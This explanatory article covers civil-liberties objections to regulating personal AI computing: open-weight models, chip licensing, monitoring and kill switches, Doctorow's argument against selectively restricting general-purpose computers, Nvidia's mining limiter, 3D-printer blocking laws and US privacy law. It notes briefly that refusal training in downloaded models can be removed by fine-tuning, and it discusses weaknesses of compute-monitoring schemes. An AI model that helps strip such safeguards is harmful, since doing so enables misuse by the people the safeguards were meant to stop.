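# Civil liberties objections to governing what individuals compute

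## What governing personal computing would involve

Compute governance is the use of control over chips and data centres to regulate how companies and individuals build and run artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern industrial-scale compute (computing power), meaning data centres that hold thousands of specialised AI chips. The civil liberties objections mostly concern personal compute, which is hardware that an individual owns and controls, such as a home computer with one or a few graphics cards. Critics argue that licensing such machines, monitoring what they run or switching them off remotely would violate their owners' privacy, property and freedom of expression. They also doubt that anyone can block one sort of program on a home computer without taking the machine out of its owner's control, because a general-purpose computer can run any program that its memory and speed allow.

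Regulators look to chips because the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and finished models) are files, which are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips differ in four ways. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them from buyers. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Very few companies make them. These points are much weaker for a home computer, which nobody can detect from its electricity use and whose graphics card came from an ordinary shop.

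### Why a downloaded model has no gatekeeper

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a cluster of chips processes huge quantities of text or images and adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, mostly before release, while generating a single answer takes very little.

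With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and runs the inference there. Each user request therefore goes to the company, which can decline it, record it, close the user's account or call the police.

An open-weight model works differently, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The user can then run the model on a graphics card with free software and no internet connection. No company sees the user's requests, so no company can refuse or report them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers train many open-weight models to decline dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can weaken that training by training the model further (fine-tuning). *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) lists the fine-tuning of released models by criminals and terrorists among the reasons governments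 want to control the flow of chips.

A government that wanted to control inference at home would have to do it through the chip, the computer's software, or laws that bind the owner.

### Licensing, monitoring and remote disabling

Licensing means that someone needs permission before acting. A current example at industrial scale is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill that would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Identity checks are a milder measure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes "know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, under which a cloud company must establish who is renting large amounts of compute and why. At home, licensing would mean needing a permit to buy a graphics card above a certain speed or to load a model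 above a certain capability.

Monitoring means collecting information about what chips are doing. Cloud companies already do much of this in their data centres for commercial reasons, recording which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network bandwidth the job uses. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their jobs. Electricity use gives a coarser signal. Training the language model BLOOM, for example, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day.

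None of this applies to computing at home. Ansari notes that cloud records do not cover machines that people run on their own premises. A gaming card drawing 600 watts around the clock uses about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, which on an electricity meter could equally be a heater. To monitor inference at home, a government would need a reporting mechanism inside the machine. Bernabei and colleagues point out that Apple already uses an on-chip mechanism to stop people installing unauthorised apps on iPhones. They ask whether a government agency should be able to tap that mechanism and log chip use and location in a national database, and they expect companies to resist.

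Remote disabling, often called a kill switch, lets someone other than the owner stop or slow a chip. Ansari describes one design in which a manufacturer places about 10,000 small security blocks across an AI chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes, and the chip needs a new cryptographic licence to keep working. The blocks would take up less than 1% of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. If a gaming card had the same circuit, it would stop or run very slowly unless its owner kept obtaining renewals from whoever held the signing key.

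Some "kill switch" proposals do not affect chips. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu sponsored in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order works because the company runs the model on servers it controls. It would not shut down copies of an open-weight model on home computers.

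The methods also differ widely in readiness. Ansari considers cloud billing records ready to use now and customer identity checks nearly ready. Metering inside the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years to spread it widely enough to matter. The H100 already contains counters that track operations and memory use, which a regulator could adapt more cheaply. But engineers built those counters for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest option against anyone determined to cheat. Measures that could monitor a chip in someone's home do not yet exist in working form, so for now regulators would depend on a cooperative company standing between the user and the chip.

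### What a home computer can run

How much this matters depends on what people can do with the hardware they own. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. In Epoch AI's data, for example, EXAONE 4.0, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights that LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, had scored 75% in December 2024. By August 2025 the frontier had moved on to GPT-5, which scored 85%.

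Small models have improved since. Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has a version with 31 billion weights. Stored at four bits per weight instead of the usual sixteen, the weights alone need about 15.5 gigabytes. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog with no named author, puts the total with working memory at about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. It reports a speed of more than 30 tokens (word fragments) a second, which is faster than most people read.

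The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier than that, but they are too big for a gaming card. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight models of any size with closed ones on an index that combines many tests. It found that the open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 according to Epoch AI, which publishes the index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that the newest open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. The obstacle to running such models at home is memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from 2025, has 235 billion weights and would need nearly 120 gigabytes at four bits per weight, while an RTX 5090 has 32. Several of the leading open models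 of 2026 are larger still.

In late 2026, a single card seems to trail the frontier by six months to two years, with the low end for test scores and the high end for demanding work. Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 12 months more than a year ago, but its researchers warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was about four months behind the frontier, a home card is nearly two years behind. Edwards and Emberson add that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models, which makes the true gap larger.

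If a dangerous capability appears in a frontier model and developers keep publishing weights, a model with a similar capability could be running on privately owned machines a year or two later. The existence of this lag matters more to the policy argument than its exact length.

### What the law reaches now

Existing AI-specific rules for the most powerful models apply above thresholds of training computation that no home computer could approach. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's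 RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also targets large developers, and a frontier-model safety bill passed in Illinois in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

If a home graphics card could sustain 10^15 operations a second, it would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the European threshold, and ten times as long to reach California's. That speed is generous for today's gaming cards at the precision normally used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations a second combined with very fast networking. An owner would need 100,000 such cards to reach that speed.

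Thresholds of this kind also don't cover someone who downloads a model and runs it, because running a model (inference) involves no training. The AI Act further exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on "deployers". Ordinary criminal law still applies to crimes committed with a model's output, such as fraud or breaking into a computer, but it applies after the fact and requires no special access to the machine.

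The thresholds have weaknesses even for the companies they target. Ansari points out that regulators rely on figures that developers report, with no independent technical check. The compute used for frontier models has also doubled about every six months, while the European threshold has not changed.

In the US Congress, three bills now compete to regulate frontier AI: MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their powers bear on companies and models:

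| Bill | Main approach | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Advanced AI models |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and risk plans, scaled to the developer's size | The largest developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers | Frontier laboratories and their models |

When Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, it was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place. The focus on big companies goes back to a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released together. It would have required "large frontier AI developers" to publish safety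 plans and submit to audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act has the broadest emergency language. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement does not mention chips or computers that individuals own. Still, the reach of all three bills will depend on their definitions. If a final text defined "developer" or "release" loosely, it could cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home and posts the result online. Even then, the rule would govern publishing the model and would not require a monitor or a switch in the hobbyist's machine.

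If a legislature regulated personal machines, a US court reviewing the law would first have to choose among three levels of scrutiny. Under rational basis review, which covers most economic regulation, a law survives if it is rationally connected to a legitimate government purpose, and the challenger has to show that it is not. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to rules that burden speech without targeting its content, requires the government to show that the law serves an important interest and that the means fit that interest fairly closely. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored measure, and few laws survive it. A court would ordinarily apply rational basis review to a licence for data centres, but it might apply strict scrutiny to a ban on running certain models at home if it accepted that running a model is a form of expression. Montana has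 written its own demanding test into a state law on the right to compute.

### Proposals for data centres and fears for personal machines

Compute-governance researchers aim their proposals at data centres. Sastry and colleagues discuss a registry of AI chips, reports from cloud companies, privacy-preserving workload monitoring and hardware-based remote enforcement. They use "AI chips" to mean high-end, data-centre-grade chips. They present these measures as illustrations, and the co-authors disagree about which would be desirable. They also advise excluding small-scale compute from governance altogether. In Congress, the Chip Security Act concerns the location of advanced chips after export, which also has little to do with home computers.

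Critics fear that the same controls will reach home computers, so that a graphics card would report what it runs, need a licence to keep running and stop when someone else orders it to. No bill described above would require that. The critics are predicting where rules for data centres will lead, and the researchers' own work gives that prediction some support. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy among the risks of compute governance. They also concede that some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need little compute, and that small-scale uses posing major risks will probably call for other kinds of control. If those risks grow while home hardware stays only a year or two behind the frontier, a government that has secured its data centres will have a reason to consider controls on home computers too.

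## The argument that general-purpose computers cannot be selectively restricted

Doubts about blocking one sort of program on a home computer predate today's AI. The best-known version comes from Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer who spent decades campaigning with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Germany, Doctorow (2011) treated the long fight over copied software, music and films as a rehearsal for bigger fights over what computers may do.

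### The wheel and the car

Software sellers first protected floppy disks by adding deliberate defects, or by making customers plug in a special device. These measures inconvenienced paying customers, while copiers patched the software to get around them. Later, companies sold films and music as encrypted files that only an approved program would unlock. They then had to stop users from saving the unlocked file, finding the key inside the program, sharing what they found and telling others how to find it. In 1996 the UN's intellectual property agency adopted a treaty that led countries to outlaw many of these acts, but copying still became easier.

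Doctorow argues that politicians who know little about a technology often regulate it well, so he does not blame stupid legislators. These politicians rely on a sound rule of thumb, which is that a specialised machine can lose one of its many features and still be useful. If someone shows that hands-free phones make driving dangerous, a legislature can ban them from cars, and a car without one is still a car. But a wheel is too simple and too general to have a bank-robbery feature that an engineer could remove, so nobody would ask for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, even though they drive away on four of them.

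Doctorow thinks a computer is more like a wheel than a car, because it has no separate features to remove. A processor carries out a small set of basic instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place to another. Spreadsheets and games are both long sequences of those instructions, so an engineer has no spreadsheet part to take out. To a legislator, though, a spreadsheet program looks like a feature of the machine, so it seems reasonable to ask for a computer that runs everything except spreadsheets.

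Some manufacturers sell machines that block certain programs, such as games consoles. Doctorow argues that these are still complete computers, with added software that watches what the owner runs and stops whatever the manufacturer has forbidden. The owner would switch this software off if they could, so its designer has a reason to hide it. Doctorow calls it spyware. His main example is Sony, which put concealed software on 6 million music CDs. The software interrupted attempts to copy the songs and made the computer misreport which programs were running.

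The last step in the argument is that when a rule fails, legislators add another. Doctorow (2018), in *The war on general purpose computers is the war on science*, compares this to the nursery rhyme about the woman who swallows a spider to catch a fly and then a bird to catch the spider. Owners find ways around monitoring software, so legislators make it a crime to investigate or bypass it. Security researchers then risk prosecution for reporting the software's flaws, and companies use the same law to lock out rival printer ink, spare parts and apps.

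This step is a prediction about politics, and it can be wrong even if the technical steps are right. Legislatures tolerate many rules that are imperfectly enforced. For example, they set speed limits without requiring a speed limiter in every car.

Doctorow expected copyright to look trivial beside later complaints about computers. He mentioned radios that new software could retune to emergency frequencies, self-driving cars, printed gun parts and machines that assemble organisms. He conceded that some programs would "even freak me out", but still thought that bans would fail, as they had with copyright. *Copyright Was Just The Beginning* (Danaylov, 2012) reprints the talk's abstract, which calls it a duty to find ways of reducing the harm without spyware but gives no method.

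The comparison with copyright is weakest when the aim is to stop a few dangerous people. Copy protection failed because one person who broke it could supply the millions of others whom film studios wanted to stop from copying. A government worried about biological weapons is concerned with only a handful of people, and stopping half of them would be very valuable. But a single failure could be catastrophic, so a filter that misses some of them might give false comfort.

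### Applying the argument to AI

Language models fit Doctorow's description closely. To produce an answer, a program turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights layer by layer, and predicts the next word fragment. Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication, multiplying rows of numbers by columns and adding up the results. Games use the same arithmetic to rotate objects and draw them in perspective. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, listed weather simulation, gene sequencing, deep learning and robotics among the uses customers had found for Nvidia's gaming cards.

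A processor can multiply two matrices without any information about what the numbers represent. Even software that could recognise a running language model would struggle to tell a forbidden model from a permitted one. If someone fine-tunes a harmless model to help with weapons, the new version has the same size and layout as the original and performs the same operations in the same order, differing only in the values of its weights.

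A model's training to decline dangerous requests is no sturdier, because it too consists only of values in the weights. According to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), removing it once took time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible and popular.

Doctorow's recent work on AI mostly concerns other subjects. His talk to the same congress in December 2025 was *A post-American, enshittification-resistant internet* ("enshittification" is his word for the decay of online platforms). According to the podcast summary *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), his 2026 book on AI deals with the investment bubble and its effects on work. *AI and amateurism*, an essay on his blog Pluralistic, is closer to this subject. In it he is "broadly very skeptical of AI", but he likes models that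 people run on their own computers because they let non-programmers write software for their own needs. He expects local models to outlast the bubble.

The essay gives a reason to value personal machines but does not discuss what to do about a local model that could help someone commit mass murder. Applying the 2011 argument to AI controls therefore means building on Doctorow's premises, and he is so sceptical of the technology that he might dispute the danger before considering control.

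The security writer Bruce Schneier has applied the argument to another current proposal, a New York plan to require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), he cites the 2011 talk against the plan. He accepts its aim but compares it to digital copy protection, another attempt to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

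A 1953 theorem in mathematical logic by the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice seems to prove Doctorow's engineering claim. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether the program has it.

Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program will ever print a certain forbidden recipe. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P silently and then prints the recipe if P finishes. Q would print the recipe if and only if P finishes, so the checker's verdict on Q would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle that question for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

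The theorem is easy to overuse because it rules out only a checker that is always right about every program. Checkers that are usually right, or that sometimes answer "don't know", are still possible, and antivirus software is an example.

A checker can block forbidden programs by refusing every program that nobody has approved, which is roughly how Apple controls iPhone apps. If the approvals are sound, the machine won't run a forbidden program, but it will also refuse a vast number of harmless ones, including new programs its owner writes. Such a machine can be built, but its owner can no longer use it as a general-purpose computer.

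A computer can easily compare a downloaded model with a list of banned ones and refuse any exact copy. But the match fails if someone changes even one weight, and people routinely compress and fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons.

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model that gives answers of limited length. It concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, on which a program may run forever. A model with fixed limits always finishes, so a checker could in principle try every prompt. The number of prompts, rather than Rice's theorem, makes this infeasible. If the model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of just 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

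Even a perfect checker of programs could not determine who would read a program's output, a further difficulty that no theorem addresses. The same explanation of a flaw in a hospital's software might help an engineer fix it or a criminal exploit it.

### Limits on quantity

Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, not how much work it does. Anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for a million steps. A regulator can likewise count operations, chips or connections without understanding the program.

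Making a computer that will not run model M is very different from making a chip that cannot join a cluster of thousands. The computer would have to recognise M even after its owner had renamed, compressed or retrained it. The chip's limit can be built into its hardware, because chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging results over connections much faster than a home network. A manufacturer could leave those connections out, or design the chip to connect to only a few others. The chip would behave the same way whatever program it ran, and would not need to report anything to anyone.

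Such a limit is much closer to taking the phone out of the car. Someone with one or two cards at home would barely notice it. Engineers can partly evade it by spreading some training over slower connections, and legitimate data centres would need an exemption. But Doctorow's reasoning gives little reason to think the limit is impossible or would require spyware.

Limits on the amount of computation work much less well against inference at home. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so the 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 needs about 62 billion operations per token, or 1.9 × 10^12 a second at 30 tokens a second. A home graphics card that could sustain 10^15 operations a second would be using less than 0.2% of its capacity. A speed cap low enough to stop the model would make the card useless for games.

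Capping memory looks more practical because many games need less than the roughly 20 gigabytes that model uses, but a cap would also restrict video editors and scientists who want large memories. An owner could get around it by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory and accepting slower answers, and regulators would have to lower it as developers fitted the same abilities into smaller models. Regulators can use quantities such as memory to tell a data centre from a home computer, but not to tell whether a particular card is producing harmful or harmless answers.

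### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics cards, has tried this kind of restriction on consumer hardware. In early 2021 gamers could not buy enough cards, partly because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by having their cards repeat a calculation called hashing as fast as possible. On 18 February, a week before its new RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Wuebbling, who ran marketing for the company's gaming cards, wrote that the aim was to get the cards to gamers. Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for professional miners.

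ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* explained that the card's limiter reacted only to Ethereum's algorithm and close relatives, so other currencies ran at full speed. Experts disagreed about how long the limiter would last. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) compared it to copy protection, which had fared badly over time. An Nvidia spokesman said that the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software through which the computer controls the card) checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

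Reports soon spread that Chinese miners had beaten the limiter. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* found these reports false after inquiries with miners and mining pool operators. The limiter first actually failed because Nvidia removed it by accident. The company admitted the mistake in mid-March and then reimposed the limit, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported. Nvidia extended the limiter to more of its cards that May. By May 2022, mining software could run most of them at full speed. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

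Nvidia had about as good a chance as anyone, because it controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver. Its limiter had to detect only one public algorithm, which AnandTech considered easy to detect. People with money at stake still defeated the limiter in about 15 months. A filter for dangerous AI models would have to recognise new targets every month.

The episode also offers some evidence that selective restriction can work, since for much of that period the limiter slowed mining while gamers kept a card that did everything else. Doctorow was right that a remote party would set rules the owner might not want, but Nvidia announced the policy openly, and the card could detect mining by itself, so the company had no need to collect records of what people ran.

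Halving the speed of a computation also hurts a miner more than a would-be poisoner. Mining has thin margins, so running at half speed can turn a profit into a loss, while someone who wants one dangerous answer can wait another minute. An AI limiter would have to stop the computation completely, which is harder than what Nvidia tried to do.

### 3D printers that refuse gun parts

American legislators are now having the same argument about 3D printers, which build objects from digital designs. Police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, Lieb (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers...*. The federal figures do not show how many were 3D-printed. Many states already restrict such guns, but the new measures apply to the printers themselves.

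New York acted first, in a budget bill that became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale of any printer without "blocking technology", with an exception for licensed gunsmiths who get written permission from the attorney general. A companion provision, the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines blocking technology as technology that can prevent a printer from starting a job until an algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. It also covers computer-controlled tools that cut material away, and it lets the state keep a restricted library of gun designs for developers to test against.

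The New York ban may never take effect. A panel of experts gets a year to recommend standards, officials then get nine months to write rules, and the ban starts a year after that, in 2029 at the earliest. If the panel finds the technology infeasible, the state need not write rules until the panel finds it feasible.

California followed on 26 September with a more cautious law. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter from July 2027 whether the standards body ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. The ban takes effect only if a standard shows that the technology is feasible. If ASTM published one by July 2027 and the department took its full two years to issue guidance, the ban would begin in mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

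The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it "stops these weapons at the source", according to *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026). In the trade-site article *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the law is "effectively neutered".

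Supporters point out that a filter can measure the shape in a file and compare it with known gun parts. An employee of Physna, which sells such technology, told Lieb that geometric search was mature and ready to use. The printer itself cannot help much, because it follows a list of movements "with no overall idea of what it is printing", as EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) puts it. EFF also argues that people can easily alter a design to escape detection. The Association of 3D Printing supports both laws, but its head told Lieb that they wouldn't work and were mainly a political statement.

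The other problem is that filters would block harmless objects. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that harmless pipes and an S-shaped wall hook could resemble gun parts. Suppose, for illustration, that one print job in 10,000 is a gun part and that a filter correctly judges 99% of gun parts and 99% of everything else. In a million jobs, it would catch 99 of the 100 gun parts and block about 10,000 innocent objects, so roughly 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. The same arithmetic would apply to a filter on AI requests if dangerous ones were as rare.

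The people drafting these bills do not seem to expect perfect filters. Under an earlier draft analyzed by the California Legislature, the state would set acceptable error rates, and a Washington State bill would also allow some missed files. But according to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*, the Washington bill also requires that a user with "significant technical skill" be unable to defeat the filter. Selling a printer without a filter could bring up to five years in prison.

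Doctorow predicted this escalation. Earlier drafts of California's bill, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), went further and would have made it a crime to disable the filter with intent to make guns. The legislature then dropped the crime and added the feasibility condition, which shows that legislators can resist the real pressure to escalate.

Filtering 3D-printer designs is easier than filtering AI requests would be. A gun part must have a shape that fits the rest of the gun, and software can measure shapes. Dangerous advice can be worded in any way and in any language, and much of it overlaps with ordinary chemistry or computer security. A filter that could interpret such requests might need to be a capable AI model. If it ran on the same home computer, the owner could alter or disable it, and if it ran elsewhere, the requests would have to leave the home.

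*Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026) describes New York's 3D printing mandate as "surveillance and censorship". Mir also told Lieb that sending designs to an online service for checking would expose people's artistic and commercial work. If a home computer had to check AI requests the same way, it would send its owner's medical questions, drafts and private code to whoever ran the service.

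## Monitoring computation and the right to privacy

Software that sent every AI request elsewhere to be checked would be the most intrusive way to monitor a home computer, but a government could also collect less information. The table lists types of information from least to most intrusive.

| Information | Possible source | What it would reveal about a home user |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Shops and payment companies | That someone owns a powerful graphics card |
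| Electricity use | The utility's meter | When the household uses a lot of power |
| Operations performed | A counter in the chip or its driver | How hard the card is working, and when |
| Identity of the model | Software that compares the weights with a list | Which model the owner is running |
| Prompts and outputs | Software that reads the text | What the owner asks and what the model answers |

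Purchases, electricity and operations show how much computing someone does or could do, but not whether the results are harmful. A government that wants to stop particular uses therefore has a reason to monitor the more private information further down the table.

A list of the models someone runs could reveal as much about their private life as a library's lending records, because people run models made for companionship, sexual role-play or questions about illness. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that monitoring circuits should collect only a few critical facts, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether training has passed a compute threshold, and never the training data. That limit is sensible in a data centre, but even a snapshot from a home computer could expose a lot, since a model fine-tuned on someone's diary or emails can sometimes reproduce passages from them.

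### A reporting rule for cloud companies

The US government came closest to monitoring AI computation on 29 January 2024, when the Department of Commerce (2024) used emergency economic powers to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to run "know your customer" checks on foreigners who rent their computing power.

The proposed rule would also have required a cloud company to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, according to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), a legal analysis that uses the rule as its main example. Such activity included tricking people into giving up passwords, flooding websites with traffic and generating misinformation. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

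Most of this is ordinary billing information. Lu is concerned that the duty to report depended on what a model could do, and that the draft did not explain how anyone would find that out. A company that knows only how many chips a customer rents cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. To comply, it might have to look at the customer's data.

The rule carried out two presidential orders, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. A 2021 order on cyber threats required the identity checks, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI was the basis for the training reports. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, but the 2021 order, which he had signed at the end of his first term, remained in force. In March 2025 the proposal was still neither enacted nor final, according to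 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The department does not appear to have completed it since.

### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 wiretapping case, courts have held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person expects to keep private, if society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect they will find such evidence, and describe exactly what they want to search.

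The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If a cloud company searches a customer's files for its own reasons and passes what it finds to the police, the customer has no claim against the company under the amendment. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as a government agent, and the amendment applies.

Lu notes that the Supreme Court has never given a clear test for telling these cases apart. Some appeals courts ask whether officials knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company intended to help them. Others ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled the search, or whether the company and the government worked together.

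The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but not to search for them, though many do. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it compared customers' files with known images, because no law required it to. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for its searches.

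Lu thinks a cloud company could use the same defense if it reported a training run it already knew was malicious. The big providers prohibit many harmful uses in their terms, so they have their own reasons to enforce those terms. But she found no public sign that they examine the contents of the models their customers train. If a new law required them to start, they could hardly claim to be doing so for their own purposes.

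On this reasoning, Lu concludes that the Commerce rule would not have made cloud companies government agents, because it required them to report only what they knew. This may be a closer question. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company could have faced civil or criminal penalties for failing to report a training run that it "should know" about. Such penalties give companies a strong incentive to look for these runs. The rule also covered only foreign customers, and people abroad with no ties to the United States have weaker Fourth Amendment claims. A version that covered Americans would be easier to challenge.

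Two appeals courts have held that officers went beyond a company's own search when they opened files that its software had flagged but no employee had seen, while two others have disagreed. If a cloud company's software flagged a suspicious training run, officials might still need a warrant to look at the data.

The same test would apply to a chip maker. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining raised no Fourth Amendment problem, because Nvidia chose to install it and the card sent no reports to the government. If a law ordered Nvidia to record which models its customers ran at home, the company would be searching on the government's behalf.

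### Records that a company holds

Even when the government does the searching, a court has to decide whether customers can expect privacy in records a company holds. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that customers could not expect privacy in their bank's records of cheques and deposit slips, or in the phone numbers they dialled. It reasoned that they had voluntarily given this information to a business and accepted the risk that the business would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

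The Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records of the phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The records gave a detailed picture of the man's life, and he had not really chosen to share them, because people can hardly take part in modern society without a phone.

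The Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones near a certain place at a certain time. Google supplied anonymous records for 19 users, more detail on nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom federal prosecutors charged with the robbery.

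The Court held that police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. The government had argued otherwise, because the data covered only about two hours and Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History feature. The Court reasoned that even two hours of movements can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that a search still counts as one when it is short. It also found that Chatrie had not freely shared his movements in the usual sense, because Google repeatedly prompted users to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it.

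The Court compared location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chatbot conversation fits easily on that list, although the Court did not mention one. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the records as Chatrie's own "papers and effects", the amendment's words for personal property. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the ruling puts the third-party doctrine in serious doubt for digital information and may affect warrants for the names of everyone who searched for certain words. Three justices dissented, partly because Chatrie had opted in.

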